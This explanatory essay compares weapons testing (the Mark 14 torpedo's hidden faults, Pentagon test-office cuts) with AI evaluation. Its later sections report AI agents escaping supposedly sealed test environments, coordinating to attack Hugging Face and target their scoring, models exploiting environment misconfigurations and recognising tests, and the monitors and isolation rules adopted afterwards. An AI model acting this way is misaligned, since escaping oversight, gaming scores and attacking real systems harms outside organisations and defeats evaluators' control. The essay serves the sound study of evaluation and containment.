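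The team's records are still useful, though the aircraft is long gone. Crews filled in data cards, recorded their comments on tape and filmed the fights. The published account cites flights 13, 40 and 56 for its finding about zooms, so a sceptical reader can look up how much fuel each aircraft had and which missiles it carried.

### What evaluators need from an AI developer

A company can copy an AI model exactly, so its testers can ruin one copy without losing the original. In principle this removes the main difficulty with the Zero and the MiG, but evaluators may still get a different version from the one the company releases, or be able to do little more than type questions into it.

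If a team's tests show that an early checkpoint can find flaws in secure software, the finished model probably can too. A reassuring result is much weaker evidence about the finished model, because the company may keep training it for weeks and add abilities that the checkpoint lacked.

Evaluators need the model both with and without its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. In an invented example, a model gives useful help with 60 out of 100 dangerous requests without safeguards, and with 3 when they are on. A team that can test only the protected version can't tell whether the model is weak or whether good filters are blocking a capable one, which matters a great deal if the filters fail. If the team has only the unprotected version, it can't tell how much danger the public faces.

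Evaluators can test a model more deeply if they have its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, the refusal doesn't show whether it could help. Evaluators who hold the weights can train a copy to stop refusing and then test whether it can. They can also study the model's internal activity. These methods are the closest they come to testing a helmet by breaking it, and neither is possible through an interface that only accepts questions.

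Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may show that a model recognised a test, or considered a harmful plan before giving a harmless reply. It is imperfect evidence, since it may leave out what produced the answer. But evaluators who receive only the answer, or the answer with a summary of the reasoning, have to guess more about how the model produced it.

### Access to the live product

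An in-house team can find it surprisingly hard to get access to the version customers use, which has its own instructions, tools and filters. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American technology companies. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, so the study is dated. The interviewees measured harms, ran red teaming and audited systems, mostly for problems such as unfairness, toxic content and misinformation. Half worked at social media companies and half at companies that sell to businesses.

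One of them, a researcher, said that product teams had not given the ethics staff endpoints that matched what customers experienced. An endpoint is an address where a program sends requests and receives the model's answers. To audit the product effectively, the staff had to write scripts to scrape data, as a determined outsider might have done. We can't tell from a single account how common this was, though two other participants also said that testing infrastructure was sometimes a low priority for product teams.

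Problems with records were more widespread. At some companies the documentation was incomplete, or nobody understood a whole model any more because the people who built it had left. Several teams that wanted to compare results for different groups of users had little demographic data, and some used language, region or postcode instead. A comparison by postcode will miss differences in how a product treats two ethnic groups in the same postcode.

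The ethics staff usually had no product of their own and little authority over anyone else's, so they depended on goodwill for access and often worked with whichever product teams were interested and had time to help. Ahlawat and colleagues describe the hours lost in looking for such teams. Relying on volunteers can also leave the riskiest products unexamined, because the teams that make them may not come forward.

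Some companies built the ethics measurements into the shared systems that engineers already used to test changes. This worked better because nobody had to ask for access each time. Even then, the staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. They were most persuasive when they could point to a legal risk, a fault that customers would notice or a public scandal. The study's title refers to the narrow ethics work that resulted.

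A faithful copy of the public product may not be enough either. For eleven months until 2026, Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off, but only on the platforms where contractors rated answers. An evaluator testing an exact copy of the public product would have found nothing wrong. Testers therefore need a list of everywhere a company runs a model, including platforms for its own staff and contractors.

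In the same case, Anthropic could check the unfiltered exchanges afterwards only because it had kept them, much as a laboratory keeps reserve samples to examine if doubts arise later. But usage logs contain people's private conversations, which is a good reason to limit who reads them and how long a company keeps them.

AI developers could adopt the batch record from Part 58 with little effort. For each test, the evaluators would record an identifier for the exact weights, along with the instructions, tools and filters in use. Anyone who later doubted a result could check whether the company had released the same system that was tested.

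### When security shuts out the testers

A model that is easy to copy is also easy to steal. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's filters, and the company can't recall it. Developers therefore restrict who may use a powerful model, which machines it may run on, and its access to the internet. Evaluators tend to ask for what a security team most wants to restrict, including the weights, the version without safeguards, and tools that let the model act.

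The security team has a reasonable case, since both the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three incidents began during tests. Each extra person with access adds a little risk too. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an intruder gets the weights through any one person, and these chances are independent, the yearly risk of a theft is about 2 per cent with 20 people and 18 per cent with 200:

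1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

The figures are invented, but they suggest giving the weights to a few evaluators and a more limited interface to the rest.

OpenAI faced this conflict in August 2026, when it paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Outsiders do not know whether that work included any safety evaluations. OpenAI evidently meant to keep testing, since it also promised outside tests before deployment. But a rule that covers all work on a model would also stop evaluations run on machines below the new standard, and the company would then learn less about the model just when it was most worried about it.

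The Navy's treatment of the Zero suggests a way round this. In San Diego, it kept the aircraft in a hangar, behind a twelve-foot stockade guarded by Marines, as CAF Utah Wing describes. The mechanics and Sanders worked inside the fence. An AI developer can likewise set up secure machines where evaluators can use the full model, with and without safeguards, but cannot copy it out, and where the company logs what they do. This takes computing power and engineers' time, and the company has to set it up before an alarming result arrives.

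Secrecy can also keep test results from people who could use them. The Foreign Technology Division classified its findings on the MiG and barred their release to foreigners. Tactical Air Command recommended that American aircraft manufacturers take part in future tests, if security permitted, so their designers could see firsthand what they had to beat.

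## Equipment and realistic conditions: what a test can show

Testers who have the real item still need somewhere to use it, something to use it on and a way to measure what happens. If these differ too much from real conditions, a test can give a precise, repeatable result that is wrong. For example, the Mark 14, the US Navy's main submarine torpedo in the Second World War, entered the war with three serious faults that years of testing had missed. The Navy did not finish finding and fixing them until the autumn of 1943.

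### Newport's budget

The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance was responsible for guns, mines and torpedoes. Its Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested torpedoes, so the developing team was largely checking its own work. A history published by the Naval Submarine League, an association that supports the American submarine force, describes the station as almost completely isolated from other engineers, especially after 1923, when it secured a monopoly on developing and producing torpedoes.

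In 1930 the Navy asked Newport to design the Mark 14, along with new torpedoes for aircraft and destroyers. The Naval Undersea Museum puts Newport's research and development budget at about $50,000 a year, and the total cost of developing the three torpedoes at $200,000. A finished torpedo was worth around $10,000, about the same as a fighter aircraft without its engine. Blowing one up therefore cost about a fifth of the annual budget, and the Navy was also afraid of running down its small stock.

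Newport did most of its testing with exercise torpedoes. These carried liquid in the head instead of explosive, and expelled it at the end of the run so that they would float and could be reused. In practice attacks, crews set them to pass beneath the target ship to avoid damaging either the ship or the torpedo. According to *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the Navy never tested a production torpedo against an actual target before the war. Japan's navy fired live torpedoes at target ships, and its torpedoes were much more reliable.

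### Two live shots in 1926

Warships of the period had armour and extra compartments along their sides, so Newport wanted its torpedoes to explode underneath, where the blast could break a ship's keel. From 1922 it worked on a magnetic exploder, later called the Mark 6, which detected the change in the earth's magnetic field near a steel hull and set off the warhead.

In 1926 the station fired two live torpedoes with this exploder at an old submarine, the L-8. One sank it, and the other ran beneath it without exploding. Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* includes official photographs of both shots. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, also counts two shots and one failure, though some accounts mention only the success. Newport did not fire another live torpedo with the magnetic exploder before the war. The Navy offered another ship as a target, but on terms that ruled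 out a live warhead.

Two shots say very little about how often a weapon fails. Let p be the chance that a torpedo fails. A 95 per cent interval leaves out any p so low that a result with this many failures or more would have less than a 2.5 per cent chance, and any p so high that a result with this few or fewer would. For one failure in two shots, the two ends of the interval are:

1 − (1 − p)^2 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.013

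1 − p^2 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.987

The result therefore fits a torpedo that fails about once in 100 shots, and it also fits one that works about once in 100.

Newport would have needed 29 shots without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one torpedo in ten fails (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). With one failure, it would have needed 46 shots. At $10,000 each, 29 torpedoes would have cost $290,000, more than Newport spent developing all three new models.

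It takes far fewer shots to discover that a weapon is bad than to prove that it is good. If half of all torpedoes fail, the chance of seeing at least one failure in five shots is:

1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97

Five torpedoes would have cost $50,000, or one year's research budget. But the 1926 trial had already produced a failure, and finding out why that torpedo did not explode would probably have taught Newport more than several further successes.

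Even 29 perfect shots off Rhode Island would have shown little about how the magnetic exploder would work in the tropics, where American submarines later fought much of their war. The exploder relied on changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, which are sharpest where the earth's field is steep. The field dips at about 60 degrees at Newport but is almost flat near the magnetic equator, and Newport did most of its testing at one magnetic latitude. The British and German navies had the same trouble with their magnetic exploders and soon gave them up.

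### The depth error

The Mark 14 also ran too deep. It controlled its depth by measuring water pressure, which increases with depth. Newport had put the sensor near the tail, where water flowing past the moving hull made the pressure lower than in still water at the same depth. The mechanism therefore steered the torpedo downwards, as if it were running too shallow.

Newport checked the depth with a recorder in the exercise head. Like the torpedo's depth control, the recorder measured pressure at the torpedo's surface, and the flow of water lowered the pressure at both places by almost the same amount. The recorder therefore showed the depth the crew had set, while the torpedo ran well below it. Checking the recorder in a tank couldn't reveal the error, because it appears only when water is moving past the torpedo.

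The effect grows with the square of speed, so it was nearly twice as large at the Mark 14's 46 knots as at the 33 knots of a slower torpedo:

(46 ÷ 33)^2 ≈ 1.9

At 45 knots, the extra pressure at the tip of a torpedo's nose equals the pressure of 88 feet of seawater. If the pressure at the sensor were too low by a ninth of that amount, the torpedo would run about ten feet too deep.

The exercise heads added to the problem. For years they weighed nearly the same as a warhead, but the Bureau then made the warhead heavier in several steps to give it more explosive power. As a result, Newport was testing a lighter torpedo than the one submarines would fire.

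The station could also measure depth by firing a torpedo through a net and seeing where it made a hole. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau of Ordnance's wartime history, explains why it seldom did so. Net tests were laborious and expensive, and a net does not hang straight in a current. When the nets and the recorder gave different depths, Newport discounted the nets, an understandable mistake since only the recorder gave consistent readings. But the recorder would have been wrong every time, however many exercise torpedoes Newport fired.

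The fleet came across the fault in 1938, when a destroyer command practicing off Coronado, California, found that half its torpedoes did not work properly. Many came up with mud on their heads, though the water was 90 feet deep. The Bureau sent a torpedo officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than to the mud.

### What Newport knew in 1941

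In October 1941 Newport tested the Mark 14 again and concluded that it ran four feet too deep, but did not tell the submarine commands. On 5 January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, the Bureau warned them of a four-foot error in an older torpedo, the Mark 10, but did not mention the same error in the Mark 14. When the fleet began to complain, the head of the Bureau ordered more tests, which gave the same figure in February and March. He told the admiral in charge of the Pacific Fleet's submarines on 30 March, and the Bureau sent a general notice on 29 April. By then crews had been at war for nearly five months, and the four-foot figure was less than half the true error.

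According to Matthews, the Bureau had meanwhile sent a team to Pearl Harbor in late January to inspect torpedoes and talk to crews. The team blamed poor maintenance, poor training and timid captains, and did not test a torpedo.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, ran his own test without the Bureau's approval. On 20 June 1942 his crews hung a fishing net in Frenchman's Bay, near Albany, and fired Mark 14s into it from 850 yards. The holes were 11 to 15 feet below the depths the crews had set, according to another Naval Submarine League account. The Bureau objected on technical grounds, so Lockwood repeated the test and again found an error of 11 feet. Newport ran its own tests after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and on 1 August the Bureau accepted that the Mark 14 ran ten feet too deep.

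Cox writes that Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, or a year's production, by the time of the first net test, with very little success. At $10,000 each, the torpedoes had cost over $8 million. Newport had avoided spending a few thousand dollars at a time on realistic tests, and crews ended up testing the torpedoes in combat.

### How one fault hid another

After the depth was corrected, more torpedoes reached their targets, but many exploded too early or not at all. Both faults had been there from the start. A torpedo that ran far below a ship might not trigger its magnetic exploder, and it never struck the hull, so the crew that fired it could not learn how it behaved on impact.

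Some invented figures show how confusing this must have been. Suppose that three independent faults each ruin half of the shots that would otherwise succeed:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

If engineers repair one of the faults completely, the success rate doubles to 0.25, but three shots in four still fail, so a crew could easily conclude that the repair had not worked.

The magnetic exploder was the next suspect. On 9 April 1943, the submarine Tunney fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, according to Cox, but exploded too early and lightly damaged one ship. Submariners thought about a tenth of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2 per cent. A premature explosion could look like a hit through a periscope, so neither estimate was reliable. On 24 June Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific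 Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic feature. Submarines under Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, who had helped to develop it, kept it on for months longer.

The crews now relied on the contact exploder, which was supposed to set off the warhead when a torpedo struck a hull. In July the submarine Tinosa crippled a large tanker and then fired at it from 850 yards, at a right angle. Torpedo after torpedo hit and failed to explode. The captain took the last torpedo back to Pearl Harbor for examination.

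Lockwood, who was now in charge there, had torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs on the Hawaiian island of Kahoolawe. There was one dud in two shots according to the Naval Submarine League account, or one in three according to Matthews, who relies here on a television documentary. Either way, the trial was too small to show how often the exploder failed, as the 1926 trial had been. But this time the Navy recovered the dud, took it apart and found that the firing pin had been released but had not travelled far enough along its guides to strike the cap hard.

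To confirm this, Lockwood's staff fitted exploders to ten dummy warheads and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate. Seven were duds. The height was well chosen. Ignoring air resistance, an object that falls 90 feet lands at:

√(2 × 32.2 × 90) ≈ 76 feet per second, or about 45 knots

The test speed was almost exactly that at which a Mark 14 torpedo struck a ship. Seven duds in ten trials give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 35 to 93 per cent for the dud rate, so even this small test ruled out a low dud rate for square hits.

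The exploder's impact mechanism had worked well in slower torpedoes, but at 46 knots the forces in a square hit were nearly twice as large and bent the firing pin's guides. Glancing hits were gentler and more likely to set off the exploder, so the crews with the best aim had the most failures. The solution was a lighter firing pin, which the workshop of the repair ship Holland could make. On 30 September 1943 the submarine Barb left Pearl Harbor with 20 modified torpedoes.

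### Why the improvised tests worked

Lockwood's tests succeeded with little equipment partly because each examined one thing. A net shows how deep a torpedo runs whether or not its exploder works, and dropping a warhead tests the exploder with no need to steer a torpedo. Neither test relied on Newport's instruments. The faults were also large, so a few trials revealed them. The same methods would not have found a fault that spoiled one torpedo in 50.

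Cox thinks that a larger budget for realistic tests and faster fixes by the Bureau would have made the Mark 14 effective much sooner. A shortage of money explains the lack of live shots well, but not the failure to find the depth error, which crews measured with a fishing net. According to the Naval Submarine League's history, British and German torpedoes had been known to run deep in the First World War, so Newport had reason to look for the problem. Secrecy also did harm, because crews did not know that the magnetic exploder existed until 1941 and had no chance to criticise it before they had to use it.

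The Bureau had some evidence for its position. In mid-1943 a report from the submarines based at Pearl Harbor listed only nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes. But a captain who hears no explosion may record a miss, so such reports will undercount duds.

*A New Perspective* defends the Bureau by pointing to the better exploders it had ready by the end of the war. It also describes how the Bureau approved the proximity fuze, a device that explodes a shell near an aircraft, after it brought down three drones in three runs. That trial was hardly conclusive, because a fuze that only just met the required success rate of 50 per cent would have had a one in eight chance of doing as well. But production testing of the fuze then went on at 14 proving grounds, while Newport used exercise heads for 15 years after its two shots. In 1943 the head of the Bureau ordered that every torpedo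 device be tested in conditions as close as possible to battle before it entered service.

### Computing power and difficult tasks

AI evaluators need computing power to run a model, environments that imitate the places where it will work, tasks hard enough to test its limits, and experts who can judge its answers. Their one great advantage over Newport is that they can run a model thousands of times without using it up. They need many runs because some dangerous behaviour may be very rare. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model does something in fewer than one run in 10,000, they need about 30,000 runs without seeing it. If each run is a long task with many steps, this takes a great deal of computing power.

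OpenAI's best-known promise of computing power for safety was to a research team, which needs the same machines as a test unit. In July 2023 the company promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment, a new team that was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team never received anything close to this and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said as he resigned that month that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

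Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew, because the promise covered 20 per cent of what it had in July 2023. If that power doubled every year, the promised amount would be only 2.5 per cent of the total three years later. A test unit would be safer with a share of current capacity, delivered on a published schedule.

By 2026 complaints about the cost of testing were more widespread. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that larger cybersecurity tests are becoming too expensive to build and run. Outside testers often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on usage, and some have less time than before. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said clients had asked for a harder version of a popular test, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws.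 To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 29 of them would cost between $1.5 million and $2.9 million before anyone ran a model on it.

One AI company told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. This would be cheaper and more realistic, but it would put strangers' systems at risk.

Easier tests stop being useful as models improve. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has since added tests of whether a model can find new flaws. If a model failed all 40, evaluators could rule out a success rate above about 7 per cent, but only on problems of the same kind. Amin Karbasi of Cisco, which built its own test because it found no suitable one, told Axios that very high scores can mean companies have trained their models on the test.

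Judging the answers can be just as hard. A layperson can't tell whether a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure would work, and a specialist's time is expensive. Developers can use another AI model as the judge, which is much cheaper. But if the two models learned from similar material, they may make the same mistake, and the judge will then mark a wrong answer as correct. Newport's depth recorder had this weakness too. Evaluators could check the judge against a small sample that specialists mark independently, just as the net provided a check on the recorder.

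### Models that recognise a test

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that models are increasingly learning when they are being evaluated. More runs won't solve this. If a model recognises all 30,000 runs as tests, the evaluators will have a precise measurement of how it behaves in tests, but this may not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models were actually connected to the internet, and they attacked real organisations. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the models may have interpreted evidence of the real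 connection in a way that let them keep believing in the simulation, but the company had not settled this question at the time of publication.

This makes the incidents hard to interpret. A model that attacks what it believes is a practice target is doing the exercise as intended, but one that suspects the target is real and carries on is dangerous. Anthropic is trying to distinguish the two cases by rerunning the models with small changes to the environment and by examining their internal activity. Anthropic also accepts that the setup contributed to the models' behaviour.

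### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was also a failure of test facilities. OpenAI had reduced its models' usual restrictions for a cybersecurity evaluation, and the models escaped a supposedly sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw.

METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 AI agents (copies of a model that act on their own) had taken part in the evaluation. They were supposed to be isolated from each other but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

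The facility therefore failed to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. Monitoring also failed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. An explosives test range has a safety zone and someone who can stop the firing. An evaluation of hacking skills needs equivalent safeguards, because the models would use those same skills to get out.

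The escape also spoiled the evaluation, because when agents target the scoring system, their scores no longer show how well they can do the tasks. OpenAI did learn that its models could carry out a real attack, but the attack harmed Hugging Face.

### What Anthropic stopped and rebuilt

The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In these cases, an outside partner's environment had been left open to the internet by mistake, so nothing had broken out of a sealed environment. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the correct configuration of the environment.

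Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards.

Before restarting its own evaluations, Anthropic added an automatic monitor that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests into better-isolated environments. It also searched the records of recent in-house evaluations and found no escapes from its own sealed environments, though models had exploited various configuration mistakes inside them.

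Outside evaluators had to accept new rules before they could resume testing. Their test environments must normally have no internet access, and they must verify this before every evaluation. They should first ask the model to look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They must also check that each task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for other ways to finish it. Prompts must state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". Earlier prompts had falsely told the models that they had no access.

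These rules make tests safer but slightly less realistic. A model that has just read a clear list of limits may behave better than one working for a customer who didn't write any. If a monitor ends a run at the first attempt to escape, evaluators can't see whether the model would have stopped by itself. They could learn more by letting some runs continue inside the second sealed environment.

Anthropic spent much of the spring strengthening its security and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It now says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. Its review of training environments had a similar gap. Automated checks flagged some faulty environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the models kept training in them.

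To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which it could cheat. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. The experiment supports Anthropic's view that faulty training environments contribute to this behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contributed to the July incidents. Anthropic chose all 80 environments because they were faulty, whereas in its normal mix it flagged problems of any kind in only a little over a tenth of environments. The test was also some way from real conditions, because another AI model simulated the results of the model's actions.

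Anthropic has said that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including a hacking exercise deliberately misconfigured so that it can't be solved within the rules. A model passes only if it gives up or reports the problem. The company still finds it hard to identify the most worrying behaviour reliably before release.

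## Staff: numbers, expertise and standing

Testers with the right item to test and good equipment can still fall behind if there are too few of them, or miss a fault outside their field. Rank also matters, because a general can ignore a junior official more easily than a senior one. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, lost posts, specialists and senior leaders within a few weeks in 2025, and auditors have since published figures for the office before and after these losses.

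### What the office has to do

Congress created DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, in 1983, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). M16 rifles had malfunctioned in combat, sometimes fatally, and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun was an embarrassing failure, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that opposes the recent cuts.

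The armed services run most of the trials themselves. DOT&E's action officers, each responsible for a set of weapon programmes, check that a planned trial can answer the question, that the service carries it out properly, and that the data support the conclusions. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, described this work in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. A test plan for a major weapon goes through many drafts, and whoever reviews them has to know enough about radar or missiles to notice what each one leaves out.

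The law sets much of DOT&E's workload. DOT&E must oversee any programme whose research and development will cost more than $525 million in 2020 dollars, or whose procurement will cost more than $3 billion, according to Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025). DOT&E can also add other programmes. *Title 10, §139* of the U.S. Code also requires an annual report by 31 January, and the 2024 edition was 498 pages long.

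The law is vaguer about staff. An older text, the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, entitles the Director to "sufficient professional staff" for these duties, but the clause gives neither a number nor a way to judge what is sufficient.

### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It could keep only one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the federal civil service. Within seven days, civilians who were not kept on were to receive dismissal notices and all contractor support was to end. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gives the text of his memo.

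The dismissals took longer than that. DOT&E issued six rounds of notices between June and October, until a government-wide pause in November, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office also won back some posts. In June 2026 GAO published these figures for authorised civilian positions:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
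|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total (added here) | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cuts were uneven. By January the cyber programme was back to nine of its ten posts, while land warfare, previously the largest area, had five of its 19.

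### Why the published counts differ

Press reports and official documents put the civilian staff before the cut at anywhere from 82 to 126. Much of the difference comes from what they counted. GAO's main figure is 126 authorised positions, of which 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 staff, including 82 civilians. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* gives 118 civilians.

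Accounts of the cut as about three-quarters or just over half can both be correct, because they use different baselines. Going from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 is a loss of 76 per cent. Going from 94 people to 46, the total that most early reports gave, is a loss of 51 per cent.

It is harder to explain why GAO's own table adds up to 89 and not 126. The table lists 14 posts for space and strategic warfare in May 2025, although DOT&E created that area only after Hegseth's memo. GAO therefore seems to have sorted the old posts into the new structure, and may have left out posts with no obvious successor, such as those in the abolished directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. This is a guess, but until someone confirms it, the table is more useful for comparing changes between areas than for measuring the total loss.

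None of these figures includes contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts their number at 100 to 200, so the office may have lost more contractors than civil servants. Counting them with the 94 staff, the office had 194 to 294 people before the cut and 46 after it, a loss of 76 to 84 per cent. Zacharias's estimate of an 80 per cent reduction in manpower is in the middle of that range.

Sources also disagree on how many programmes are under oversight. GAO counts 265 in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, a fall of 92. Breaking Defense took 173 as the number in May 2025, before some 90 removals, which would leave about 83, but GAO's table shows that 173 is the number after the removals. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reports a fall from 251 to 152, but counts only programmes whose operational testing the office oversees. The full list also includes programmes overseen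 for live fire testing, in which testers shoot at a vehicle or aircraft to see how well it and its crew survive.

### Programmes per post

Dividing programmes by authorised civilian posts gives a rough idea of the workload:

265 ÷ 126 ≈ 2.1 before the cut

173 ÷ 30 ≈ 5.8 in June 2025

173 ÷ 45 ≈ 3.8 in January 2026

On these figures, the load per post had risen by about 80 per cent by January. If the starting number is 89, as in GAO's table, the starting load becomes 3.0 programmes per post and the rise is only about 30 per cent. A third calculation covers only posts in the four warfare areas, leaving out the front office and the cyber programme. Those areas had 62 posts at first, then 17, then 28, so the load per post went from 4.3 programmes to 10.2 and then to 6.2.

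All three versions count a fighter aircraft and a radio as the same amount of work. They also leave out the military staff and the contractors, whose departure probably added much to everyone else's workload.

A more serious problem is that the ratio improves whenever a programme leaves the list, whatever the reason. Some programmes left because they had finished testing or merged with others, some because the Pentagon had cancelled them, and others because DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary. A cancelled programme reduces the work without any loss, but a programme that the office drops because nobody is free to watch it reduces coverage. With 30 posts, DOT&E could have restored its old ratio of 2.1 programmes per post by cutting its list to 63.

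POGO reports that the programs removed from DOT&E's oversight of operational tests include the Next Generation Squad Weapon, which covers the Army's new rifle. This is awkward for the Pentagon because failures of an earlier rifle were among the reasons Congress created the office. The Army can still test the new rifle itself, and the removal doesn't show that anything is wrong with the weapon.

DOT&E already oversaw few of the weapons on the "middle tier" pathway, a streamlined route meant to get new equipment to troops quickly. Congress gave the office an extra $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. By February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110. Action officers told GAO that the services might use this pathway to avoid some operational and live fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to add oversight of middle-tier programmes to the office's legal duties.

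### The loss of specialists

Action officers told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know well, or both. They said the office now lacked expertise in fields such as electronic warfare, which includes jamming enemy radar and resisting such jamming.

A large cut is especially hard on small specialisms. Suppose that an office with 89 people keeps 30 of them, chosen at random, and that only two people understand electronic warfare. The chance of losing both is:

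(59 ÷ 89) × (58 ÷ 88) ≈ 0.44

With four specialists, the chance of losing all of them falls to about 19 per cent. This assumes that staff are cut at random. Sensible managers choose more carefully, and GAO found that DOT&E protected some of its capacity, but Hegseth's seven-day limit left little time to work out what each person knew.

An officer new to a programme can check whether a service has carried out its test plan and filed its report. The officer needs more knowledge to notice that a missile's seeker was never tested against the jamming it would meet in war. Because that test was never run, there is no bad result for anyone to find, which is why GAO's auditors worried about "undocumented" shortfalls.

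Contractors held much of DOT&E's specialist knowledge. Many worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research centre that the Pentagon funds. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they are people "you can't just grab off the street". Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, said he would have liked access to them when he held a similar job. IDA's president told staff in a letter obtained by CBS News that the institute could not keep its current staff numbers without the DOT&E work. If those analysts take other jobs, a later Secretary who restores the budget will not get them back straight away.

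### Rank and access

The office's deputy directors used to belong to the Senior Executive Service, which gave them roughly the standing of a two-star general. The reorganisation abolished those posts. Action officers at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary federal pay scale, took on the deputies' duties alongside their own programmes but had no authority to supervise anyone. The Director told GAO that he was trying to turn the action officers' jobs into supervisory posts at the same grade.

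According to the Office of Senator Warren, GAO found that senior deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes and had made the services take its views more seriously. The deputies also provided continuity, since the Director is a political appointee who tends to leave with the President. A programme manager who dislikes a test plan therefore gains less by waiting for a new Director, because a career deputy who knows the programme's history is likely to remain.

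A GS-15 who has followed one aircraft for ten years may be more useful in a dispute than a newly arrived executive, despite their lower rank. The new deputies, however, have management duties as well as a larger set of programmes to cover.

Stopping IDA's contract also disrupted the remaining staff's access to raw test data for about two months, because IDA managed the office's central store. That was about as long as the 60 days DOT&E had to wait under Hegseth's memo before it could ask for contractors again. The disruption came just as action officers were taking over programmes from departing colleagues and most needed the old results. GAO has suggested that the Pentagon consider keeping such data in a store of its own.

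The office also lost secure workspace. Much of its work involves classified information, which people may read and discuss only in specially protected rooms. An action officer without a place in one can't study a classified test report, even with the right clearance and enough time. A count of posts doesn't include lost workspace, so the office's capacity probably fell by more than the ratios suggest.

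### The case for a smaller office

Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The services have their own test organisations, so DOT&E's work does overlap with theirs. The Pentagon said the reorganisation would return the office to its original job of oversight.

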